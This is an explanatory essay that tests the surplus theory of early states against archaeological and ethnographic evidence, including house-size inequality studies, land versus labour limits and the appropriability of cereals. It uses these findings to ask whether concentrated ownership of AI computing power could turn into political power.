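# Agricultural surplus, hierarchy and the concentration of AI computing power

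## The surplus theory and the question it raises about AI computing

According to the surplus theory, human societies came to have rulers because farming let people grow more food than they ate. The extra food supported people who did not farm, and some of them became kings, officials and soldiers who lived on what farmers handed over. In *The Origin of the State*, Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021) call this the conventional theory and trace it to Adam Smith and earlier scholars, but they think it is wrong in an important respect.

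The surplus theory is now relevant to debates about artificial intelligence. AI companies depend on enormous amounts of computing power, and a small number of firms own much of it. Several writers have compared it with the resources that made earlier owners powerful. Stored grain may have given a few people lasting control over many. Computing power might do the same for its owners, or it might only make them rich. To judge which, we need to know which steps in the theory explain how hierarchy arose and whether those steps have equivalents in AI computing.

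### Five links from farming to rulers

The theory is easiest to examine as a chain:

1. Farming raises output.
2. Output exceeds what the farmers need.
3. Someone stores the excess.
4. The store feeds people who do not farm.
5. Some of those people become rulers, with soldiers and taxes.

Adam Smith argued in the 1770s that once one family's labour on improved land can feed two families, half of a society can feed all of it and the other half is free to make other things. He also explained how surplus food gives its owner power over other people. A Tartar chief whose herds could maintain a thousand men had nothing to buy with the surplus, so he used it to maintain a thousand men. Because they depended on him for their living, they fought under him and accepted his judgments. Smith's example was a herder rather than a farmer, and he traced the beginnings of inherited rank and government to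 herding peoples, since hunters owned nothing worth more than two or three days' labour and had little to guard.

The archaeologist V. Gordon Childe (1950), in *The Urban Revolution*, turned the idea into a sequence that could be looked for in excavations. He wrote of a "social surplus", the food a farmer grew beyond what kept him and his family alive. Neolithic villages, which he put at 200 to 400 people on average, grew too little of it to support anyone who did not produce food. Even experts in such small societies had to find their own food. Among the Ona of Tierra del Fuego, for example, a skilled flint-worker spent most of his time hunting. According to Childe, this changed when irrigation in the valleys of the Nile, the Tigris and Euphrates, and the Indus raised yields, and boats made it easy to bring food to a few centres. Farmers gave the little they could each spare as tithe or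 tax to a god or a divine king. Temples and palaces kept it in granaries, and priests, officials and military leaders absorbed a major share and so formed a "ruling class". In this account, concentration mattered as much as quantity, because Childe thought the surplus would otherwise have been too thinly spread to serve as capital.

Childe also recorded a case that fits poorly with the first link in his theory. The Maya built cities with temples, writing and a calendar. Yet as he understood their farming, they had no plough, wheel, metal tools or animals for milk or meat, and they cleared fields by the same slash-and-burn method as Neolithic villagers in Europe who never built a city.

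A popular modern version comes from the geographer Jared Diamond. In *Farmer Power*, a chapter of *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), he estimated that an acre typically feeds 10 to 100 times as many farmers and herders as hunter-gatherers. Farmers can also guard stored food because they stay near their fields, while a wandering band has no way to protect meat it can't eat within a few days. Once food can be stored, a political elite can take control of what others produce, claim a right to tax it, and spend its time on politics. Stored food also feeds full-time soldiers. Diamond's example is New Zealand, where the Maori won striking victories but could not maintain a standing army, and 18,000 full-time British troops eventually wore them down.

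Diamond called food surpluses a "prerequisite" for centralised, stratified societies, which is a weaker claim than calling them a cause, because a society with a surplus might still have no kings. Mayshar and colleagues reject even the weaker claim. They argue from data on many past societies that crops a tax collector could seize mattered more than the size of the harvest.

### From first fields to first states in Mesopotamia

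Mesopotamia, the land around the Tigris and Euphrates in what is now mostly Iraq, had the first large literate cities, so the chain ought to show most clearly there. People lived in a permanent village at M'lefaat, in the north, by about 9500 BCE, according to a chapter outline from Oxford University Press. The timeline in a Macmillan textbook puts the start of crop raising at around 9000 BCE and plough agriculture at around 7000. For the southern plain, where the cities grew, the Metropolitan Museum of Art gives later dates of about 6200 to 4000 BCE for the Ubaid period, a time of villages and small towns, and about 4000 to 3100 for the Uruk period.

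In *Historical Government*, a survey of early states, the economist Heldring (2025) places the first Mesopotamian state at Uruk, starting around 4000 BCE. Writing followed by about 3200. Between 2900 and 2350 there were more than a dozen largely independent city-states in southern Mesopotamia, and then the Akkadian dynasty built an empire. Earlier writers saw Uruk as a central bureaucracy that collected and redistributed goods, and Childe's account of priests who kept the granaries is an example of this view. According to Heldring, modern scholars see a much less formal state, through which a set of communities coordinated with one another.

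The first state appeared some five thousand years after the first crops, so the theory cannot be right that surplus quickly produces rulers, at least for Mesopotamia. No plausible error in the dates would change that conclusion, but the order of events within the Uruk period is less certain. The Metropolitan Museum notes that the ancient Near East still has no universally accepted chronology, and *Towards an Absolute Chronology of Early Mesopotamia*, Wencel's doctoral thesis on radiocarbon dating, describes understanding of the period's chronology as limited. An error of a century or two could change whether large stores appear to come before or after officials, and the five links are a claim about that kind of order.

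### Surplus, specialisation, hierarchy and state

*Surplus* means output beyond what producers need to live and to keep producing, so next year's seed is not surplus. *Specialisation* means that some people work full time at something other than getting food, so the Ona flint-worker does not count. *Hierarchy* means lasting ranks of authority above the household or village. Researchers measure it by counting levels of jurisdiction (headman, district chief, king) or tiers of settlement, from hamlets up to a capital.

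*State* is harder to define. Heldring quotes a 1970 definition by the anthropologist Robert Carneiro, who meant a political unit covering many communities, with a central government that can draft people for war or work, collect taxes and enforce laws. Heldring finds such definitions too restrictive and too European, and counts any stable political community that provides public goods as a state. The Alur of Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, for example, recognised a king who mediated disputes and was supposed to bring rain, but he had no monopoly of force and no civil servants. They had a state by Heldring's definition but not by Carneiro's. Because the surplus theory tries to explain how surplus leads to soldiers and taxes, it has to explain states in the narrower sense, meaning stable authorities over many communities that can tax, command and enforce.

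Wealth inequality is different from any of these, although people often take evidence for one as evidence for the other. Archaeologists find houses far more easily than evidence of who obeyed whom, so they measure floor areas and calculate a Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when all houses are the same size, to 1, when one household has everything. The introduction to *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin* describes this method and the long-entrenched assumption that once advanced farming took hold, regular surpluses and private property made rising inequality inevitable. Unequal houses are good evidence of unequal wealth but poor evidence that the people in the big houses could tax or command the people in the small ones. *The emergence of urban scaling in Ancient Southwest Asia* calculates a Gini coefficient for the houses at each site and separately records the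 site's rank in its settlement system and the number of levels in that system.

Concentrated wealth and political power can exist separately. Heldring points to scholars who describe the earliest Mesopotamian states as egalitarian. Smith described the opposite case, in which rich men lost their power. In his account, Europe's great landowners once had little to spend their rents on except feeding retainers and tenants, who obeyed them. When merchants began to offer manufactured luxuries, the landowners bought those instead, dismissed the retainers, and could no longer obstruct the king's courts. They were still rich, but their wealth had bought obedience only while they spent it on supporting people.

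### What compute is

*Compute* is the AI industry's word for processing power. It covers the specialised chips that train and run AI models, the data centres that house them, and the calculation they deliver. A model is a file containing a very long list of numbers, called weights. To train one, engineers run vast amounts of text and other data through it and adjust the weights slightly at each step, which can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Answering a request with the finished model, which engineers call inference, takes a tiny fraction of that computation, but the total used for inference grows with the number of users and requests.

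Developers want so much compute because adding more has so far kept helping. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that models trained with more compute have scored better on benchmarks for over a decade, across several orders of magnitude, though no one knows whether this will continue. Developers also need chips for research experiments, for generating artificial training data, for later rounds of training and for serving customers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reportedly spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. Better algorithms have not reduced demand, because developers who can train the same model with less compute go on to train a larger one or serve more people. According to the essay, no company pursuing advanced AI has ever had "enough". This is a problem for the analogy with grain, because a farmer needs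 only so much grain, while developers' need for compute has no clear limit, which makes it hard to say where need ends and surplus begins.

### Control of AI and power over people

If a few owners came to hold most of the world's compute, they might control the development of AI, deciding which advanced models exist, what those models do, and who may use them. Separately, they might gain power over society, using AI to make other people do things, or stop them from doing things, whether or not those people agreed.

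Figures about chips are direct evidence of who controls AI development, but only indirect evidence of who has power over society. A company might lead the field for years and still pay its taxes, obey the courts and lose customers to a cheaper rival. A government that has never trained a model might gain more power from AI than any developer, by requiring developers to serve its police or army. States already have some control over who can develop AI. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and the IAPS paper cites those controls as proof that governments can steer access to compute, if imperfectly. Owning compute is like holding the granary in the surplus theory, where priests and kings also had to turn grain into obedience. Chip counts don't measure whether the owners of compute can do the same with it.

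The IAPS paper likens compute to oil and steel-making capacity because it is scarce, concentrated, controllable, and useful both economically and militarily, and it cites the American oil embargo of 1941 against Japan. This comparison mostly concerns rivalry between states that already govern their own people. The pseudonymous essayist vizierprime instead compares compute to a landed estate. The essayist argues that others need compute to produce anything, so its owner collects rent, and that compute will support something like the armies and political authority that great estates once supported. The essay covers the step from rent to authority in only a few lines, although Smith's landowners failed to keep turning their rent into authority.

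Neither writer uses grain as the model for compute. Oil and land are things a producer needs, but early rulers also used grain to support people, so a comparison with grain has to explain how owning compute leads to commanding people. The comparison seems weakest here, because compute can't feed anyone. However, the IAPS author suggests that compute may become directly convertible into many forms of cognitive labour as AI agents improve. An owner could then get the work of clerks and analysts without having to support human workers.

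### What a historical comparison can establish

A comparison with early farming can show which conditions mattered for hierarchy. Two regions might have grown equally large harvests, but only one could store its crop, and only that one developed chiefs and taxes. That would suggest storage mattered, and we could then ask whether anyone can store compute. This test works even though crops and compute have little else in common.

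The historical record cannot show how likely a society with a surplus was to form a state. Heldring maps eight places where states arose without outside influence, but adds that scholars disagree on the list and describes the eight as to some extent the "winners" among many contenders. The sample is small, and scholars chose these cases because they succeeded. Estimating a probability would require counting all the societies that had a surplus and never formed a state, many of which left neither monuments nor writing. The successful cases also differ too much to treat as a single outcome, since some had rulers and officials while others had nobody obviously in charge.

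Even a perfect count would give the rate only for farmers who started without a state. The owners of AI computing power live under governments that already have courts, tax offices and armies, and they must gain any power over other people from those governments, alongside them or with their help.

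## Farm output, scarce land and the timing of inequality

Farming certainly raised food per acre. Diamond estimates that an acre could feed 10 to 100 times as many farmers as foragers. A surplus, however, depends on food per worker. If a field feeds fifty people and needs all fifty to work it, none of them can stop farming to become a priest or a soldier. There is little sign that early farmers had food to spare. Bowles and Fochesato (2024) argue in *The Origins of Enduring Economic Inequality* that early farming probably yielded no more calories per hour of work than hunting and gathering had. The first farmers also tended to be smaller and less healthy than the foragers they replaced.

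Output per worker did rise later, with ploughs and irrigation. Even then a surplus might not have lasted, because people with more food can raise more children.

### How extra food becomes extra people

In a simple model, a village has a fixed amount of land. Its yearly harvest is 10 times the square root of the number of farmers, and each farmer needs 1 unit of food. The square root means that each new farmer adds less to the harvest than the one before, because they all share the same fields. With 25 farmers, the village grows 50 units and needs 25, so half the harvest is left over.

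Well-fed families raise more children, so the village grows. At 100 farmers it harvests 100 units and needs all of them. If it grew to 121 farmers, it would harvest only 110 units, and hunger would reduce the population again. The population therefore settles at 100, with nothing left over.

Now suppose that better tools double the harvest for any number of farmers, to 20 times the square root of that number. The 100 farmers then have a large surplus, but it shrinks as their numbers rise.

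| Farmers | Harvest | Food needed | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, before the improvement | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 100, before the improvement | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 100, just after it | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 225 | 300 | 225 | 75 |
| 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 |

The village settles at 400 people. Productivity has doubled and the population has quadrupled, but each person eats exactly as much as before. The same happens with any other improvement. If the harvest is A times the square root of the number of farmers, the population settles at A². An archaeologist who dug up the larger village would find four times as many houses and might easily take them as a sign that people were better off.

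The English economist Thomas Malthus made the general argument in 1798, and scholars still use it. The archaeologist Patrick Kirch, for example, made diminishing returns to farm labour central to his model of how a state formed in Hawai'i.

The village model leaves out time. A population growing at a steady half a per cent a year needs nearly 280 years to quadruple, and the village would take longer because its growth would slow as the surplus shrank. That is long enough for someone to take control of the surplus. But in Mesopotamia about five thousand years passed between the first crops and the first state, and population could have caught up with many farming improvements in that time. The model also assumes that no one takes the extra food before it can feed more children, whereas a tax could leave grain with a collector even after the village's population had reached its limit.

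### People who stop when they have enough

Farmers in the model always work as hard as they can, but real farmers who can feed a family in fewer days may take the other days off. *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions* (Kerig, Crema and colleagues, 2025) cites the Russian economist Alexander Chayanov for this possibility, in which people become more productive but produce and eat no more than before.

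The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued in *Stone Age Economics* (1972) that households in many small societies work until they have met their customary needs and then stop, well short of what their land and labour could yield. In his account, chiefs and obligations to kin pushed them to produce more. Critics have disputed his figures on how little foragers worked, but the argument about farmers depends only on farmers valuing rest above extra grain that somebody else will eat.

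Harry Pearson objected to the idea of a natural surplus in his 1957 essay *The Economy Has No Surplus*. He argued that no fixed level of need exists above which surplus begins, because a society decides how much food it needs for feasts or gifts as well as for meals. It also decides whether to set anything aside, and for whom. He wrote that surpluses available for a particular purpose have "definite institutional requirements".

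Childe faced the same difficulty. In a 1946 passage that Bowles and Fochesato quote, he wrote that society "persuaded or compelled the farmers to produce a surplus", but he did not explain how. If someone compelled them, that person already had power, and the surplus was a result of hierarchy as much as a cause of it. Pearson's objection does not explain where the compelling institution came from, and a ruler with an army still has to feed it. But it does mean that the ability to grow more food is weak evidence that anyone grew it.

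### Measuring inequality from house sizes

Archaeologists can rarely measure a surplus directly, so the best test of the effects of higher output uses houses. In April 2025 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a group of studies based on a shared database compiled by more than two dozen specialists in different parts of the world.

The researchers calculated a Gini coefficient of floor area, including storage space, for each site with at least five dwellings from about the same period. With their correction for small samples, five houses of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 square metres have a Gini of 0.25, and five houses of 20, 20, 30, 40 and 90 square metres have a Gini of 0.40.

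Kohler, Bogaard and Ortman (2025), in *Introducing the Special Feature on housing differences and inequality*, measure inequality by house size because archaeologists have always recorded the dimensions of houses and people tend to build bigger when they prosper. Comparing houses within a single site also holds climate, materials and local custom roughly constant. The researchers checked some of their results against written records and generally found good agreement. Inscriptions from the Greek island of Delos imply a Gini of 0.51 for wealth, and the houses there give 0.54. Spanish colonial documents imply 0.8 for income in Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, and its houses and palaces give 0.75. Both places were highly unequal and left written evidence, so they are a weaker check on results for the villages of early farmers.

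House sizes probably understate differences in wealth. Ortman, Bogaard and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality*, found that storage takes up a smaller share of larger houses. They infer that prosperous households turned their grain into money, valuables or favours owed to them, none of which needs much room. Some rich people also owned several houses. The researchers therefore treat floor area as a fair guide to income but only a minimum estimate of inequality in wealth.

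Differences between houses may not reflect influence at all. In some farming communities in New Guinea, which Kerig and colleagues use for comparison, a "big man" gained prestige by gathering pigs and shell valuables and giving them away. He kept little of the wealth, and his house was no grander than his neighbours'. The six communities they examined had an average Gini of only 0.25.

Any single Gini estimate is also uncertain. Bowles and Fochesato compiled a separate set of estimates from houses, storage, land and grave goods, and found that the 95 per cent confidence interval for an archaeological Gini was 0.377 wide on average. That is wider than most of the differences that matter here, so one site provides little evidence. Averages over hundreds of sites are more informative, provided that the sites are comparable.

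### When houses became unequal

*Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies* (Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the studies, covering 1,173 sites and 47,019 dwellings over more than 10,000 years. It dates each site by the number of years since farming became common in its area, to align regions where farming began at very different times.

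| Years since farming became common | Sites | Average Gini | Regions with most sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, or no farming | 121 | 0.22 | US Great Plains, East Asia |
| 0 to 1,500 | 367 | 0.25 | East Asia, south-eastern US |
| 1,500 to 3,000 | 335 | 0.33 | Central Mexico, south-eastern Europe |
| 3,000 to 4,500 | 241 | 0.34 | Britain, southern Andes |
| Over 4,500 | 103 | 0.37 | West Asia, south-eastern Europe |

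Inequality hardly changed for the first 1,500 years. Kohler and colleagues conclude that domesticating plants cannot itself have caused lasting inequality, and that economic elites, at least, usually emerged long after people had settled down to farm.

The size of each step is less reliable than the delay. Different regions dominate different rows of the table, so part of the jump from 0.25 to 0.33 may come from comparing Mexican towns with East Asian villages. The specialists used the sites they knew and could get data for, which left only 14 from Africa and few from the tropics. Housing for enslaved people is also hard to identify. But the delay appears in several parts of the world, though it is somewhat shorter in Asia and longer in Europe. A biased selection of sites seems unlikely to have produced it in all of them.

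The researchers suspect that farmers in Europe could move to empty land. For about 2,000 years after farming reached an area, people tended to found new settlements nearby instead of crowding into the old ones, so they seldom competed for the same fields. The village model has a fixed amount of land, so it would not apply to them until the empty land ran out.

Nearly all the later growth in inequality took place in settlements that belonged to a larger system, such as a town with villages around it. Small settlements outside these systems kept an average Gini of about 0.25 whether or not their people farmed. In the millennia before large empires, the Gini of the biggest settlements was typically about 0.10 higher than that of small ones. Kohler and colleagues could not tell whether the growth of towns made households more unequal or inequality helped create towns.

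Their statistical model considers many possible influences at once. Houses were more unequal at sites that ranked high in a settlement hierarchy, where land limited production, and where people rode animals. Iron smelting was associated with less inequality, although it surely made many people more productive. Perhaps iron tools helped poor farmers more than rich ones, or cheap iron weapons gave commoners more bargaining power. The model accounts for about a third of the variation between sites, leaving most of it unexplained.

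### Did higher productivity bring inequality?

Kerig and colleagues studied three innovations that should have raised output: growing crops, keeping animals, and using animals to pull loads or ploughs. They compared houses in nine regions during the 2,000 years before and after each became common. Typical Ginis stayed mostly between 0.2 and 0.3. Inequality rose slightly after people took up crops and, if anything, fell after they began to keep animals and use them for pulling. In every case, the range of plausible estimates included no change. For the Andes this may only reflect too few sites, but in West Asia the range was narrow and close to zero, which is better evidence that inequality changed little.

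The researchers conclude that rising productivity is necessary for greater inequality but not sufficient. Their evidence better supports the claim that it is not sufficient, but even that support is weakened because they inferred higher productivity from the arrival of new methods instead of measuring how much food people produced. If Bowles and Fochesato are right that early farmers got no more food for an hour's work, then productivity did not rise during part of the period the researchers studied.

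Ortman and colleagues estimated productivity from the average size of houses in each region and period. More productive societies were somewhat more unequal, but average productivity accounted for only 13 per cent of the variation in inequality, and settlement size accounted for 6 per cent.

They also examined 111 cases of change from one period to the next to see whether the largest houses had grown faster than the smallest. Where they had, inequality rose, which is close to true by definition. But this was unrelated to how fast houses were growing on average. In some places, including Archaic Greece, houses became larger and more equal at the same time. Because the study estimates both productivity and inequality from the same floor plans, it cannot replace direct evidence about harvests. Still, if larger output reliably led to inequality, two such different approaches should have found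 more evidence of it.

### Scarce workers and scarce land

A better predictor is what limits production. Production is *labour-limited* when the main constraint is the number of free workers. This is usually true of people who farm small, well-manured gardens with hoes, because there is more land than they can weed and another worker is worth more to them than another field. Production is *land-limited* when the main constraint is land or some other asset that people can own and pass on. This includes plough oxen and forced labour, since an enslaved worker's labour belongs to someone else.

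Bogaard, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *Labor, land, and the global dynamics of economic inequality*, classified sites in the same database as labour-limited or land-limited. They used plant and animal remains, the scale of terraces and irrigation, written records, and accounts of later societies in the same regions. The average Gini was 0.239 at the 734 labour-limited sites and 0.394 at the 442 land-limited sites. Storage space, which they could measure at far fewer sites, showed a difference in the same direction.

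The gap also appears within regions. In Europe, which has more than 190 sites of each kind, labour-limited sites average 0.237 and land-limited sites average 0.349. In Asia the averages are 0.247 and 0.417, and in South America they are 0.239 (35 sites) and 0.488 (19 sites). The comparisons within North America and Mesoamerica mean little, because North America has only two land-limited sites and Mesoamerica has only one labour-limited site.

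This result may explain why inequality rose only long after farming began. Labour-limited sites stayed at around 0.25 however long ago their region had taken up farming. The worldwide average rose because more places became land-limited, which could happen only once people had filled the good land nearby or found a way to farm so much of it that it ran short. Population growth, which removes the surplus in the village model, also makes land scarce.

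Some of the evidence used to classify economies as land-limited is also evidence of the inequality that the classification is meant to explain. For example, Mesopotamian texts describe elite households lending oxen to sharecroppers, which shows that some households were richer than others. Plant remains and cattle bones avoid this problem, but they are not available everywhere.

There is also plenty of overlap. Scarce land made inequality more likely but did not determine its extent. Teotihuacan in Mexico and Mohenjo-daro in the Indus valley were large, land-limited cities with fairly equal houses, and Bogaard and colleagues suggest that collective government may have kept them equal. Among land-limited sites, the size of houses and settlements accounts for about 30 per cent of the variation in inequality.

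The Americas had no oxen to pull ploughs, so land-limited farming there depended on terraces, canals and drained fields that people built by hand. These economies were less durable than the ones with plough animals in Asia and Europe. Average inequality in the Americas eventually fell as labour-limited farming returned, while in Asia and Europe it kept rising.

### Why land stays in a family and strength does not

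Bowles and Fochesato explain the difference between scarce land and scarce labour through inheritance. In their model a person's wealth depends partly on their parents' wealth, partly on the average wealth of the society, and partly on luck. A number called β measures how strongly wealth passes from parents to children. If β is 0, the children of the rich do no better than anyone else, and as β approaches 1 families keep nearly all of their advantage. In the long run, inequality settles at

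inequality = (size of the shocks) / (1 − β²)

Inequality here means the variance of the logarithm of wealth, and the shocks are gains and losses from events such as a bumper harvest, a theft or a disease in the herd. Shocks create new differences in wealth in each generation, and inheritance determines how much the old differences persist.

To estimate β, Bowles worked with the anthropologist Monique Borgerhoff Mulder and others on a study of two generations of families in recent small-scale societies. Land, tools and livestock had a β of only 0.089 among farmers who used hoes, and 0.605 among plough farmers and herders. If a couple has four times the typical wealth, their child can expect to have about 1.1 times the typical amount among hoe farmers and 2.3 times among plough farmers and herders. In the second group, the grandchild can still expect about 1.7 times.

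Part of the reason is that a worker has only one body, cannot store up years of work in advance, and may not pass on strength and skill to a child, whereas a family can keep adding fields and pass them all on. Custom matters too. In many hoe-farming societies, land returns to a wider kin group when its holder dies, and other customs broke up wealth during the owner's lifetime. These customs are easier to keep when land is worth little. Among farmers in the Gambia in the 1940s, 1 per cent more land raised output by only about 0.11 per cent. Among herding households in Ethiopia in the 2000s, 1 per cent more livestock raised output by about 0.84 per cent.

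Forced labour removes the natural limit on wealth in workers. Even where labour is scarce, an owner can accumulate enslaved people as property, set them to work on more land than a family could farm, and leave them to heirs.

Inheritance explains only part of why land-limited societies were more unequal than labour-limited ones. Bowles and Fochesato compared the two in western Eurasia (Europe, the Mediterranean and Mesopotamia) and attributed about 35 per cent of the extra inequality to stronger inheritance, about 52 per cent to larger shocks, and the rest to the two together. They suggest that people who relied on fewer crops and animals, and shared less food, were more exposed to good and bad luck. The calculation assumes that ancient families passed on wealth much as recent ones do, which excavation cannot test.

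### Why lasting inequality came so late

Bowles and Fochesato argue that sustained high inequality appeared in western Eurasia at least four thousand years after farming began, a longer delay than Kohler and colleagues found. The estimates differ partly because the two studies define the delay differently. Kohler and colleagues count from when farming became locally common to the first marked rise in inequality. Bowles and Fochesato look for when inequality as high as in later states became normal rather than temporary. They also adjust their figures for missing poor households and other biases, so their Ginis are higher.

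Their explanation centres on the ox-drawn plough. A pair of oxen let a household prepare between two and fifteen times as much land as it could with hoes. But the animals took a long time to train, and in Mesopotamia a team ate as much barley as farmers set aside for the next year's seed. A team was not worth keeping on less than about five hectares, so only already better-off households could afford one.

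A household with plough oxen would want more land, and the land was worth more to it than to a neighbour with a hoe. It could therefore get the land without force, by offering the neighbour a deal that left both better off. Since one team could plough more than a family could harvest, the former hoe farmer could work for the plough owner at harvest time or become a tenant. As others bought oxen and did the same, land near the settlement ran short. Workers were now plentiful, and their alternative was to go back to hoeing or move to distant fields. The authors call this account conjectural, but it explains how inequality could grow among armed farmers who had no ruler to hold them down, a question the surplus theory leaves open.

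Their figures fit the account. Among societies without a state, the average Gini was 0.355 at 90 labour-limited sites and 0.577 at 16 land-limited ones. Most of the gap remains after they allow for a general rise in inequality over time.

The plough is a less certain cause of inequality than scarce land. Kerig and colleagues expected inequality to change when ploughing reached West Asia and Europe, but found no clear change. They point out that where land is plentiful, farms may all grow to the size that one ox team can plough, which would make households more equal. Bogaard and colleagues note that early farmers in these regions already used cattle for pulling, on small intensive plots as well as large ones. The earliest land-limited sites in Bowles and Fochesato's own data are in what is now Bulgaria, where the scarce assets were copper and salt. The plough probably mattered because it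 made good land scarce over a much wider area than a salt spring could affect.

Researchers can follow this process over time in the upper Mun valley in Thailand. Villages there grew rice by labour-limited methods and were fairly equal. During the Bronze Age some families at Ban Non Wat gained control of long-distance trade in bronze, marble and seashells, and their graves became far richer than those of their neighbours. The rich graves continued for about eight generations and disappeared after bronze became easier to get. Later the monsoon weakened, people built irrigation works to cope, and inequality rose again. Because inequality rose, fell and rose again as the scarce asset changed, a slow general trend cannot explain the pattern.

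The Chumash, who lived by fishing, hunting and gathering on islands off southern California, show that the asset need not have anything to do with farming. Almost everyone made shell beads, which ordinary households traded for food on the mainland, some forty kilometres away. Few could afford the large plank canoes that carried the beads across, so the canoe owners controlled the terms on which people could trade, and from about 1150 CE they became a hereditary elite. For the comparison with compute, this suggests looking at who owns the inputs that limit production rather than at how much AI systems produce.

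States added to inequality that already existed. At western Eurasian sites with early, loosely centralised governments, which Bowles and Fochesato call "archaic proto-states", the average Gini was 0.706, and it was higher in the slave economies of the Roman Empire. Inequality began rising before these governments appeared, so their rulers cannot have started the rise. It is harder to say how much they added to it, because every proto-state in the data was also land-limited.

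Bogaard and colleagues come closest to the missing comparison, with 86 labour-limited sites in settlement systems of three or four tiers, such as those around Cahokia, the mound city near modern St Louis. Among labour-limited sites, houses were no more unequal where the settlement hierarchy was taller. The average Gini was 0.276 where there were only two tiers, 0.232 where there were three and 0.213 where there were four. But the sites are few, and tiers of settlement are not the same as a state that can tax.

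## Crops that could be stored, counted and taxed

Scarce land helps to explain why some households grew richer than their neighbours, but not how governments began. Rulers, soldiers and officials live on food that other people grew, so a government needs food it can collect and store. Mayshar and colleagues use *appropriability* to mean how easily someone other than the producer can find a product, take it, carry it off and keep it until it is needed. They argue that hierarchy arose where people came to depend on highly appropriable food, mostly cereals, and that the size of the harvest mattered little.

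### Grain in the barn, roots in the ground

A cereal crop ripens all at once, so farmers cut it within a short period and live on it until the next harvest. A family that eats one sack of barley a month therefore has twelve sacks when the harvest ends, even if it needs them all. Anyone who wants to take the grain knows when to come. Dry grain also keeps well and holds a lot of energy for its weight, so it can feed soldiers months later and far away.

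Cassava, a starchy root that many people in the tropics live on, is much harder to take from farmers than grain. Farmers can dig it up at any time of year, so they don't need to store much, and it rots soon after it leaves the ground. Roots and tubers are also about 70 per cent water, so they are heavy to move for the food they contain.

Farmers have used these differences to protect themselves. During the Dutch Wars of 1557 to 1609, villagers along the Spanish army's route left their potatoes in the ground and dug up only what they needed, because soldiers would not dig while there was grain in the barns. In modern Malawi, some women, especially single women, grow bitter, toxic cassava even though it takes much more work to prepare, because thieves prefer the other kind.

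In *Against the Grain* (2017), the political scientist and anthropologist James C. Scott called grain uniquely "visible, divisible, assessable, storable, transportable, and 'rationable'" (quoted in the newsletter Adjacent Possible). An assessor can grade a field by its soil, cut a sample patch just before the harvest and work out roughly what the farmer owes. "History records no cassava states," Scott wrote, and he said the same of yams, taro and sweet potatoes. He thought the first states resembled protection rackets, forcing people to grow grain, taking some of it as tax and using the proceeds to exploit them further. Mayshar and colleagues share his view of grain, but note that he did not question the idea that a surplus had to come first.

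### How a levy can create a surplus

In the village from the previous section, n farmers harvest 10√n units of food, and each farmer needs 1 unit. Without a ruler, the village settles at 100 farmers, who eat everything they grow. According to the surplus theory, nobody can live off this village because it has nothing to spare.

Suppose a collector takes 20 per cent of every harvest anyway. In the first year the 100 farmers grow 100 units and keep 80, so they go hungry. Some die, some leave, and families raise fewer children. As their numbers fall, each remaining farmer has more land and harvests more. The decline stops at 64 farmers, who grow 80 units, hand over 16 and eat 64. They are as well fed as the original 100 were before the collections began, and the village now has a permanent surplus.

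| Share taken | Farmers | Harvest | Eaten by farmers | Handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 10% | 81 | 90 | 81 | 9 |
| 20% | 64 | 80 | 64 | 16 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 80% | 4 | 20 | 4 | 16 |

The surplus exists only because someone takes it. If the collector left, the village would grow back to 100 farmers and eat the whole harvest again. The table also shows why a ruler who plans to stay might tax moderately, since taking 80 per cent brings in no more than taking 20 per cent.

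Mayshar and colleagues use this reasoning to reverse the surplus theory. They accept that farmers in hierarchical societies produce a surplus, but they think the elite created it. They also point out that hunter-gatherers became more productive over thousands of years without acquiring rulers, because the extra food supported a larger population, as it did among early farmers. The surplus theory doesn't explain why better farming led to rulers when better hunting didn't. Storage could explain the difference, because hunter-gatherers mostly ate food soon after they got it and left little for anyone to seize.

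A ruler need not shrink the village if bandits are already robbing it. If bandits took 30 per cent, the village would settle at 49 farmers, and a ruler who kept the bandits out and took 20 per cent would allow it to grow to 64. But the example does not explain how the first collector became strong enough to take food from 100 hungry people. The researchers say they cannot directly test whether surplus led to hierarchy or hierarchy led to surplus, because both theories predict that the two will occur together.

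### Why a better harvest may not help a ruler

The researchers also built a formal model in which farmers choose between cereals, which bandits and tax collectors can take, and tubers, which they cannot. If a field can yield 100 units of cereal or 80 of tubers, farmers will accept a tax of at most 20 units. At a tax of 25 units they would keep only 75 units of cereal, so they would plant tubers and the ruler would get nothing.

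If the land improves and both yields rise by 100, the field can produce 200 units of cereal or 180 of tubers. The farmers are far richer, but the most a ruler can take is still 20, because that limit depends on how much more the field yields in cereals than in crops a collector can't reach. Better land raises the limit only if it widens that gap. If both yields doubled instead, to 200 and 160, the limit would rise to 40.

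A state in the model must also cover the fixed cost of keeping bandits away. If that cost were 15 units a field, a state could survive where cereals had an advantage of 20 units but not where the advantage was 10.

Farmers in the model are better off with a selfish ruler than with bandits, because the ruler can promise a tax low enough to make cereals worth planting and because fewer people live off the farmers. Suppose the first person to prey on a village takes 10 units, a second adds 6 and a third adds 2, and anyone can get 6 by foraging. Three bandits will come, because they share 18 units and each still gets 6. A ruler who pays collectors 6 each will hire only two, because a third would bring in just 2. The farmers' advantage depends on the ruler keeping promises and stopping every bandit. The researchers give no evidence about bandits and say their main argument does not need them.

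In New Guinea, higher yields did not lead to rulers. The sweet potato arrived in the 17th century and quickly became the staple. Output and population rose considerably, and people slaughtered more pigs at communal festivals, but the highlands remained divided among warring tribes. If the same reasoning applies to compute, the total amount matters less than whether anyone besides its owner can find, take, move and keep it.

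### Evidence from 1,248 societies

The researchers' best-known test uses the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a database of preindustrial societies that the anthropologist George Murdock published in 1967. They kept 1,248 societies, most of them recorded in the 19th century and the first half of the 20th. The atlas grades hierarchy in five steps: no authority above the local community, petty chiefdoms, larger chiefdoms, states and large states. The main calculations cover the 952 societies whose land suited the crops in question. Of these, 437 had no authority above the community and 93 were states or large states.

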